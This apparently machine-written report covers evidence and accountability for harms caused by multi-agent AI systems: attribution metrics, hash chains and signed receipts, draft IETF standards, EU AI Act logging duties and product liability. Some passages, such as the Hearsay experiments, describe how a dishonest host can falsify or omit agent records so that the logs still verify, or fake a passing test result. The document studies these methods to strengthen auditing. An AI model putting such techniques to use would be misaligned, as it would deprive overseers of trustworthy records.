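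HANSARD measures how much the removal of a group of agents *S* reduces the probability of harm:

*v*(*S*) = *P*(harm) − *P*(harm without *S*)

A "synergy residual", ρ, then compares removing all the agents together with removing them one at a time:

ρ = (*v*(all) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) − *v*(C)) / *v*(all)

| Arrangement | *v*(A), *v*(B), *v*(C) | *v*(all) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can complete the rejection | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
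| All three agents must act in turn | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |

A value near 1 means that the agents produced the harm as a group although none was individually decisive.

Investigators can also identify A's part by removing A and keeping the other agents' actions the same as in the original run. B and C did nothing with the application, so without A the applicant is not rejected, and A counts as a cause. This method fails if A and B both recorded a rejection, because removing either one leaves the other's rejection in place. The search would then find no individual cause, and only ρ would show that the group had produced the harm.

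A high ρ doesn't show intent, because companies often run spare copies of a program for reliability, and these look the same as agents arranged to hide responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues have not calibrated the measure, and they acknowledge that replay may be invalid if a model company changes its model without notice.

### Limits on what an investigator may conclude

HANSARD reports cause, responsibility and accountability separately. It identifies causes from the replays. Responsibility is a numerical share of the harm, based on the Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the group. Three interchangeable agents would each receive a third. Accountability concerns the people or organisations behind the agents, and depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened.

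The available evidence limits each finding.

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest finding allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An ordinary trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one witness, with proofs of integrity and completeness | A description of what the system recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus support from replays | A claim about the cause |
| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses in separate organisations | A claim that names a person or organisation |

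An operator who did not set up sealed recording in advance can never get above E0, which seems too strict for some cases. Under these rules, the three matching identifiers from OpenAI and Hugging Face would support only a hypothesis unless both companies had sealed their logs, even though a coincidence was very unlikely. The tiers are more useful as a warning against naming a culprit on the basis of one company's log.

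### Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, and its design makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the rule, where *rᵢ* is entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and ∥ means "joined to":

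*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ* ∥ *hᵢ₋₁*)

A toy hash function shows how this works. The log records each certificate result as the applicant's number followed by 0 for "pending" or 1 for "invalid", so 420 means applicant 42 is pending. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of (37 × the entry) + (11 × the previous hash), and the chain starts from 300. Someone later changes applicant 42's result from "pending" to "invalid".

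| Entry | Original | Hash | After the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 507 | 411 | 507 |
| 2 | 420 | 117 | **421** | **154** |
| 3 | 431 | 234 | 431 | **641** |
| 4 | 441 | 891 | 441 | **368** |

If the editor changes only the entry, a checker calculates 154 where the log contains 117 and detects the change. But an editor who controls the whole log can also replace the last three hashes to make the chain consistent again. A checker can detect this only if somebody else kept the original final hash, 891. The checker can also use that copy to detect the removal of entry 4, which leaves a valid chain of three entries.

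Operators can therefore deposit the latest hash somewhere they do not control, for example with a timestamping service or in a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust an operator who keeps the append-only log entirely in-house.

Adding a secret key to the hash also helps, because an editor without the key cannot calculate valid replacement hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on ten-entry logs with five kinds of tampering, including deletion and reordering, and detected all 500 attempts. This is unsurprising, since the simulated attacker had no key. The test did not cover an operator who has the key, or the removal of entries from the end of the log.

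A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the vendor signs a result, the employer can prove that it came from a holder of the vendor's private key, but cannot forge the vendor's signature.

A verifier may have to work through all the later entries in a simple chain to check one entry. A Merkle tree makes this faster by hashing the entries, then repeatedly hashing pairs of hashes until one value, the root, remains.

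```
              root
            /      \
       H(1,2)      H(3,4)
       /    \      /    \
     H(1)  H(2)  H(3)  H(4)
```

To prove that entry 2 is present, the log's operator supplies the entry, H(1) and H(3,4). The verifier hashes the entry, combines the result with H(1) and then with H(3,4), and compares the outcome with the published root. Each level halves the number of values, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes, which is two for four entries and about 20 for a million. The employer could use such a proof to disclose one applicant's entry without handing over the other 119.

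### Where the recorder stands

These techniques protect existing entries, but an entry's contents depend on who writes it and what the writer can observe. The table compares four positions for the certificate check in the recruitment case.

| Position | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the host | Text sent to the model, its reply, the tool call and the result received | What happened inside the vendor's systems | The employer, or an intruder in the host |
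| In the tool server | The request received and the result sent | The model's input and the agent's other tool calls | The vendor |
| In the gateway | All tool calls that pass through it, in order | Calls to the model and calls that go around the gateway | The employer, which runs the gateway |
| With an outside witness | The traffic it observes, or the hashes it receives | Anything that does not reach it | The witness, or a party that sends it false data |

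The host is the easiest place to put a recorder. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the code that carries out tool calls signs a receipt for each one with a key the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The employer could forge one, because it runs the code that holds the key. *InterSAGE* (2026) moves the key into an isolated component, which protects entries made before an intruder took over the agent.

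*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol, Sello, in which the service that receives the call holds the signing key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The employer could not forge the mail company's receipts even if it controlled the host and the gateway. A receipt was 467 bytes and took about 0.45 milliseconds to create on a laptop, excluding the time to reach a real public log. Figuera reported that no services had adopted Sello, and saw no inherent incentive for them to do so.

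A gateway can sign receipts for tool calls without the tool server's cooperation. *Acta Signed Receipts* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format in which each receipt records the tool, the time and the decision to allow or refuse the call. A receipt can show that the gateway allowed the agent to send a letter, but not that the letter was sent.

Outside witnesses either countersign a log's Merkle root, so that its operator can't replace the history unnoticed, or observe the traffic itself. Those who countersign may see only hashes, which don't let them judge whether an entry is true. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) uses notarised transcripts of encrypted web connections, which prove what a service returned without requiring changes to that service. It calls the resulting record of outputs and tool calls a verifiable execution trace.

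The overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call. The host can still suppress results or show only favorable ones. The method also assumes that the service itself behaves correctly, so the vendor's false entry about the college would arrive with a valid proof.

### A certificate check signed by both sides

The vendor and the employer could also sign the same receipt. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a format in which the party that carries out a call signs the receipt, and the party that requested the call can sign it too. If the employer's host collected the 120 results from the vendor's tool server, the receipt could contain the following.

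| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Executor and caller | Background-check vendor; employer |
| Tool | `get_check_results` |
| Input | Hash of the check number |
| Result | Hash of the 120 results |
| Outcome | Success, no failure type |
| Time | Time of completion and duration |
| Signatures | One from the vendor, one from the employer |

This would fill a gap in the evidence, because the only copy of the results is in the employer's transcript. An investigator could hash that copy and compare the hash with the receipt. A match would show that the vendor had signed for the same text, including the 40 "invalid" results, and that the employer had not altered it later. The receipt would still record "success", because the vendor's server worked correctly, even though the entry it returned was wrong.

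The second signature can also be weaker evidence than it appears. The draft advises the caller to check that it requested the call, but does not require it to verify the result. xkumakichi warns that two signatures are not independent evidence if one operator controls both keys, and that two parties can agree to sign a false record. Only the executor asserts the time. The caller may also refuse to sign, leaving the investigator with only the vendor's account.

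Old receipts can also become impossible to verify, because verification uses the signer's current public key and a receipt does not identify the key that signed it. If the vendor replaces its key and discards the old one, a complaint months later could rely on a genuine receipt that nobody can verify. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep their old public keys.

### Logs that were false from the start

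In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain protects against a dishonest host. They made a coding agent's host omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The host's hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the false records after they were written. An outside ledger of the traffic between the host and the model exposed all 28.

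They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In tests with GPT-5.5, this or a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. The records looked orderly and complete, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Careful readers missed most alterations when they had no second record for comparison. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and gave readers the altered and original versions separately. By majority vote, human readers identified 37% of the altered versions and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered versions and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals.

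Comparing each record with the ledger worked much better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but the original rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced the false alarms to one by adding exceptions after reading those records, so the later test is better evidence. All the tasks were short coding jobs, however.

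A ledger of model traffic can contain false information. In another experiment, the host changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or either record. Only a separate log of the programs that had run revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 cases.

The party that runs the ledger could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model company's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. A customer with a zero-retention agreement would have no stored copies to check against.

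Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better signatures cannot reveal missing entries. In one history, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it sends the same two and an unapproved third, but logs only the approved two. The signed logs are identical, so no check of the log alone can tell the two histories apart.

A single genuine email sent without approval disproves the claim that a person approved every email, provided the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. In Zhao's constructed example, the agent's signed log contains three emails and the gateway's contains four, but the logs don't show whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth.

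### Sequence numbers and separate counts

Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. If a witness numbers the 41 requests for rejection letters and number 19 never reaches the log, the gap appears as soon as number 20 arrives. HANSARD numbers each channel's records separately, so an investigator who receives only the mail records can still see that one is missing.

The numbers reveal a missing request only if the witness numbered it. A letter sent through an unrecorded channel leaves no gap, and a dishonest recorder can leave out a request and number the rest from 1 to 40. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that no safeguard within one organisation can defeat such a recorder. If the mail company independently counts 41 requests, the investigator knows to look for another request.

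Public logs of receipts have a similar weakness. Figuera points out that a log operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold another ten. Each proof would show that a receipt is in the log, but not that the employer had received all the receipts. To check for missing receipts, the employer could download and search the whole log, or ask services to publish their receipts in several logs run by different operators.

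### Competing drafts at the IETF

Receipts from different companies are useful together only if the companies prepare the data the same way before hashing it. For example, the word "hello" produces one hash with its quotation marks and another without them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not yet agreed on a standard for agent receipts.

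The IETF does have a general standard for signed statements in public logs, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts this architecture to agents. In *Agent Action Receipts*, Sahu (2026) lists several other drafts with signed and linked records, and acknowledges that neither signing nor linking is new. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless somebody updates them.

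*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and each service record their own part under a shared trace identifier. An independent auditing service would sign the records and register them in a public log. The design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record, or of operators who collude across all the roles. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session towards forming a working group on the subject, but the request was declined on 6 July.

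An IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes that the minimum fields for these records include the action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing which 40 applicants received letters. Whether the law requires tamper-evident logs is a separate question.

### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

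Data-protection laws can require an organisation to erase personal data, but a hash chain is meant to reveal any deletion. If the recruitment log itself contained the applicants' details, erasing one entry would make the next hash impossible to check.

The usual answer is to keep the content outside the chain and put only its hash inside:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*H*(*rᵢ*) ∥ *hᵢ₋₁*)

The operator can then erase the entry *rᵢ*, keep *H*(*rᵢ*) and still verify the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies a similar idea in a gateway, which clears the encrypted content but leaves the log's rows in place. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future record formats to allow registering hashes alone. HANSARD would keep hashes for years after the content has expired.

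Erasing the content removes most of its value as evidence, because the remaining hash can't show what the vendor returned. If someone else, such as the employer, kept a copy of the results, an investigator can still check that copy against the vendor's signed hash.

A hash may also fail to hide short or predictable content. If an entry contains only an applicant's number and "valid", "invalid" or "pending", anyone who knows the number can hash all three versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the operator keeps the value secret and deletes it with the content. But the employer then needs its own copy of that value to prove that the text it kept is genuine. The time of registration still reveals that an interaction took place.

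## The EU AI Act: who must log, who must keep the logs and who may see them

Much of the record-keeping in agent systems, including signed logs, is voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make some of it compulsory for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Such a system must be able to log events automatically, and the companies that make and use it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. In the recruitment example, the duty to keep logs would fall mainly on the employer, and probably not on the background-check vendor, whose false database entry led to the 40 rejections.

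The Act assigns most duties by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The Agentic AI Foundation, or AAIF, points out that a powerful model does not in itself make an agent high-risk, but screening job applicants may. A system can be exempt from the classification if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The recruitment agent is very unlikely to qualify for this exemption, because it marks applicants as rejected and sends the letters.

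### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

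| Type of high-risk system | New starting date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates apply to the articles on logging, instructions, retention, authorities' access and suppliers (Articles 12, 13, 19, 21, 25 and 26). Of these, the amendment reworded only Article 25.

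A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm that began selling a recruitment application in 2026 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the logging rules. Few agents stay unchanged for long, but the amendment does not specify whether a new model or an extra tool server is a significant change.

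It is less clear when the duty to report incidents starts. Article 73, which covers these reports, is outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until the new dates, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, so it is hard to see who would have to file a report before December 2027.

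### What the system must be able to record

According to *Article 12* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for" automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must provide traceability suited to the system's purpose, so the system must be able to record events relevant to three aims.

| Purpose of the log | What it could reveal in the recruitment case |
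|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | All 40 rejected applicants attended the same college |
| Helping the provider monitor the system after sale | Other employers that use the application see similar rejections |
| Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation | The agent is sending letters that nobody has approved |

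These purposes are mainly about noticing problems. A daily count of rejections by college might reveal the pattern, but an investigator looking for the cause would also need the vendor's answer for each applicant.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. These systems' logs must include when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even if these rules covered recruitment, the log would record which vendor database was used, but not what it contained on Monday.

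The duty concerns what the system can record. A provider could supply a host with full logging and a deployer could then switch part of it off, as the employer's administrator did with approval for letters. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, so the provider can reduce this risk by stating in them that logging must stay on.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Without that explanation, a reader could easily misread records such as OpenClaw's subagent transcripts and blame the wrong party.

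### Agents, log formats and tool calls

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* states that the Act does not mention AI agents by name. This was true until July 2026, when the amendment added an annex of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The annex creates no duties for agents, and AAIF is still right that agents have no separate legal category.

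The Act does not prescribe a log format, so a company could use OpenTelemetry spans, a transcript or a database table. It lists required fields only for biometric identification, and it does not expressly require a system to log every tool call.

There is still a good argument that an agent's log must include many of them. Article 12 requires that the way the system functions be traceable, and the recruitment agent functions largely through tool calls. Without a record of the vendor's results and the status changes, nobody could trace a wrongful rejection through the system.

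This argument applies to calls that affect a person or provide the basis for a decision. It is weaker for a routine request for a list of tools, although a changed tool description can also cause harm. AAIF goes further than the text of the Act and advises companies to record tool requests and results, along with the model and policy version in use.

The case for tamper-evident logs is weaker. A Help Net Security piece concedes that Article 12 does not use the term "tamper-proof", but argues that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have altered it unnoticed. It concludes that signed and linked records would satisfy the purpose of Article 12. The piece's author is developing a product that signs agent logs.

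A regulator has less reason to trust a log that its owner can rewrite. The need for traceability therefore supports giving logs some protection against later changes, especially where the owner might benefit from altering them, but Article 12 does not require any particular technique. Signing a log does not ensure that its entries were true when written, and an unsigned log can still be useful if another company's records support it, as the Hugging Face investigation showed.

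Standards could settle some of these points. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Help Net Security names two drafts, prEN 18229-1 on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC DIS 24970 on AI system logging. Both were unfinished in spring 2026, and in July the amendment still cited late standards as a reason for the postponement. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 12, and the amendment added deployers' duties to the topics they must cover.

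### Six months for logs under a company's control

Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs that those systems generate automatically, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, but each must keep only the logs under its control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Such an exception is most likely to come from data-protection law.

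Six months is much longer than OpenClaw keeps its running logs or many companies keep their traces. An employer that records only a sample of its traces would also need a separate log of the events that Article 12 covers.

The Act does not define "control". An employer clearly controls a log on its own server and clearly does not control a model company's private abuse log. The developer logs that Google stores for its Gemini customers are harder to classify. If they form part of the high-risk system's logs, the customer might have to export them before they expire.

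*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) identifies the same difficulty with any component that a system reaches over an API. The system's provider typically has no access to the component operator's logs, and with cloud services it may have access to only part of them. The Act does not transfer the duty to the company that controls those logs unless that company is itself a provider or deployer of the high-risk system.

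### Who may see the logs

Under Article 21, a competent authority can make a reasoned request for access to logs under a provider's control. In the recruitment case, the software firm may have none, because its application runs on the employer's servers. The authority would then have to ask the employer for the logs. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities but, unlike Article 21 for providers, does not expressly require them to give access to logs.

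The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises some systems. These include most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. For example, the AI Office would supervise a recruitment agent sold by the model company, while a national authority would normally supervise one sold by an independent software firm.

When the AI Office supervises a system, the amendment lets it inspect premises, copy records and demand explanations of how the system works. It can also order an operator to retain data and documents, which could stop routine deletion during an investigation. But the Act's definition of an operator covers providers, deployers, importers and similar parties, and does not mention suppliers of tools. The AI Office might therefore be unable to use this power to make a background-check vendor preserve its database.

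National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request records through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If that authority doesn't have the records, it must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating the 40 rejections could therefore get records that the employer would not give to an applicant.

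The applicants have weaker rights under the Act. They can complain to the authority, and anyone significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. Neither right includes access to the logs, although disclosure rules in liability cases may provide it.

### Written agreements with suppliers

An agent's provider needs information from the companies that supply its parts. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text explicitly lists AI models alongside tools, services, components and processes. The AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements, but companies will not have to use them.

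The article does not mention logs, but Schnurr suggests that the agreements should cover them. Suppliers could disclose whether they log how their part of the system operates, and share the relevant entries when the provider suspects a risk. To protect trade secrets, the most sensitive material could go to a regulator or a trusted third party. Schnurr would let suppliers refuse requests that do not serve a specific duty under the Act, since a company with thousands of customers could otherwise receive large numbers of speculative requests.

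Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. This exemption may hinder an investigator less than it seems. If the employer runs an open-source mail server on its own machines, it controls all the logs, and the software's author has none to share. A service that is free to use but lacks an open-source licence does not qualify, and Schnurr notes that web services rarely have one.

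A larger problem is that the agreement is between the supplier and the provider. In the recruitment case, the vendor and the mail company have accounts with the employer (the deployer), and the software firm (the provider) may never have dealt with either. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, describes parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". If the employer, rather than the software firm, connected the vendor's server, the vendor could argue that Article 25 does not apply to it.

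Schnurr would accept that argument. On this view, a supplier should have duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, rules for high-risk AI would spread to ordinary web services whose operators may not even know that an agent is calling them. Suppliers further up the chain would pass information on under their own contracts. This approach is practical, but it would leave the provider with no claim against the vendor.

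The amendment also made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The new clause refers to "providers and operators", so it is unclear whether a tool supplier that fits neither definition could be fined. A model company is more exposed, because the definition of a provider includes developers of general-purpose models.

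### Reporting a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the AI Office supervises the system, they report to that office instead. Providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines below run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

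| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The recruitment case would count as a serious incident only if it led to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A wrong rejection is not automatically such a breach, but it could be one if, for example, most of the college's students belonged to an ethnic minority and the error amounted to unlawful discrimination. The employer might not be able to tell this from its logs, because a log of certificate results need not include anyone's ethnicity.

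Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. If the employer waited ten days to tell the software firm, the firm might have only five of the 15 days left to report, depending on how a court or regulator read "where applicable". The provider can submit an incomplete report first and complete it later, so it does not need to fully reconstruct the incident within the 15 days.

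After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. Before reporting the incident, for example, the software firm could not test a theory by rewriting the code that shortens long results.

This rule would not have preserved the most important evidence in the recruitment case. The vendor corrected its entry on Wednesday, before anyone had complained, and it was not the provider or conducting an investigation under the Act. The rule also does not expressly stop a model company from updating its model or deleting old requests. The provider has to secure that material itself, by contract or by asking for it promptly.

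The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. A policy brief written after May 2026 still calls the guidance a draft.

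Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft guidance does not address this duty. If the recruitment model misread "pending" as "invalid", the software firm and the model company might each have to report the error, under different rules and possibly to different authorities.

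### The duties in the recruitment case

The table assumes that the software firm sells the host as a recruitment system and that the Act's high-risk rules already apply to it. The entries for suppliers depend partly on how regulators interpret Article 25.

| Party | Likely role | Logs it must keep under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm that makes the host | Provider | Those under its control, such as diagnostic logs sent back to it; perhaps none |
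| Employer, which also runs the gateway and the database tool server | Deployer | The host's automatic logs, and probably those of the gateway and database server if they are part of the system |
| Model company | Supplier of a general-purpose model | None under the six-month rule; a contract may require more |
| Mail company, which runs the mail tool server | Supplier of a service | None under the six-month rule; a contract may require more |
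| Background-check vendor, which runs the third tool server | Supplier of a service | None under the six-month rule; a contract may require more |

The employer's entry depends on where the AI system ends. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count modular components that combine to influence a high-risk decision as one system, including in agentic systems. This would make it harder for the employer to claim that its gateway is separate from the agent.

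On the same reading, the vendor could delete its tool server's log after a week without breaching Article 19 or 26. If the server is part of the high-risk system, its log is one of the system's logs, but neither the provider nor the deployer controls it. If the server is outside the system, the retention rules do not cover its log. The vendor could also overwrite the college's entry in its database, and the AI system would not necessarily log the change.

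Only the employer, whose decision the applicants are disputing, would have a legal duty to keep a record of the results the vendor returned. The Act does not require anyone to keep a second copy for checking that record.

The roles would change if the host were a general-purpose agent that the employer had adapted for recruitment. By changing the purpose, the employer could become the provider and have to ensure that the system could log events. The software firm would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

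### Whether contracts can fill the gaps

Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, argues that the Act's rules suit single systems better than agents from several companies. Each provider monitors its own system's interactions and has no established way to combine its findings with those of other providers. After an incident, each company reports what its own logs show, so it is possible that no authority will receive a complete account.

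To show that this matters, the brief cites an experiment that combined Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they worked together and in less than 3% when they worked separately. Both are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the example shows how combining two components that seem safe on their own can create a fault.

Several of Nugteren's proposals concern evidence:

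- Agents would carry verifiable identifiers, so that investigators could establish which ones took part in an interaction.
- Technical standards would include logging requirements that work across providers, with enough detail to reconstruct a sequence of interactions.
- Deployers would get templates for specifying logging and agent identification before they buy a system.
- The Commission and the AI Office would develop guidance on joint investigations, including the minimum information that providers should share.
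- Users, researchers and civil society groups could notify the authorities of suspected incidents.

Nugteren wants companies to test such measures in pilots before they become formal standards. Nugteren also recommends considering whether agents with enough autonomy should count as high-risk regardless of their use. Classifying them this way would extend the logging duties to many more systems, including some that do little harm. Nugteren accepts that a rule would have to depend on the tools an agent can reach as well as its autonomy.

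The proposal for joint investigations is based partly on the low scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for failure attribution. Later methods do better but still make many mistakes even when they have complete records, and a provider with only its own logs would usually be in a worse position.

The opposing view, for which Schnurr makes much of the case, is that companies can solve these problems through contracts. Contracts already connect companies that exchange services, and those companies know their part of the supply chain better than a regulator does. They can revise an agreement quickly when they add a tool or replace a model. Providers also have a commercial reason to choose suppliers that help them comply. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose corporate members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input.

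A few contract clauses would make incidents in the recruitment system much easier to reconstruct. The employer could require the vendor to keep each result for six months, preserve old versions of its entries, and freeze both after a complaint. The mail company could agree to log a correlation identifier. These terms would cost little compared with a new public system for joint investigations, and the employer could have them in place before December 2027.

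But Schnurr suggests that regulators may need additional mechanisms where contracts are insufficient. A small employer has little power to change a large model company's standard terms, and a written agreement seems infeasible for a web service that an agent first contacts while running. Companies may also stop cooperating voluntarily after a serious incident, when each has reason to fear blame. Article 73 does not oblige suppliers to help with the provider's investigation, so any such duty has to come from Article 25 and the contract under it.

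Contracts seem better for deciding what regular suppliers record and how long they keep it, because those choices vary from one service to another. They work less well when a supplier refuses to produce its records, or when an agent harms a company that has no relevant agreement with the agent's operator. Contracts also do little for the rejected applicants, who are not parties to them and have to rely on an authority to request the logs.

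## Record-keeping and incident rules outside the AI Act

A person harmed by an AI product may be able to obtain its logs through a court. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, a judge can order a defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant withholds it, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive does not require anyone to keep logs.

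In the US, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires securities firms to keep detailed records for years and to hand them to regulators, but gives customers no right to see them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the securities industry's self-regulatory body, has added guidance on AI agents.

| Question | Product Liability Directive | SEC Rule 17a-4 | FINRA's AI guidance |
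|---|---|---|---|
| What must firms record? | Nothing specific | Trades, business communications and other listed records | Nothing new; it suggests logging prompts, outputs and agents' actions |
| Who must keep the records? | Nobody | Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves | The same firms, if they choose to |
| For how long? | No minimum | Usually three or six years | No set period |
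| Who may demand them? | A claimant or defendant, through a court | The SEC, self-regulatory bodies and state regulators | No additional right |

### Which harms the directive covers

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, so it can cover an agent. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

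The directive would probably not help the 40 rejected applicants in the recruitment case. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover a lost chance of a job, so most of the applicants would have to rely on other laws.

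A private user's claim fits better. Suppose a customer asks an assistant app to remove duplicate photographs from her online album, and the agent deletes 3,000 photographs that had no duplicates. An app firm makes the host, a model company runs the model, and a storage company runs both the album and the tool server that connects the agent to it.

The storage server may have returned a wrong list of duplicates, the host may have cut the list short, or the model may have misread it. The customer's only evidence is her instruction and a half-empty album. Even if she wins, her compensation may be small, because national law decides whether she can recover more than her financial loss.

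### What the customer has to prove

The customer can sue without knowing which component failed. The app firm is liable as the manufacturer, including for defective components that it connected to the product or allowed someone else to connect. A component can be a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, which probably describes the storage server. The app firm could therefore be liable whether the fault was in the server, the host or the model.

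Her position is weaker if she connected the storage server herself, because the app firm could argue that it never consented to the connection. Whether it consented is hard to settle if the app accepts any server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), since the firm has allowed such connections in general but may not know about this one.

To obtain the app firm's transcript, the customer must bring a claim and present enough evidence to make it plausible. Her instruction and a list of the deleted files might be enough. The court must then order the firm to disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the firm to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could help if the transcript is several million tokens long.

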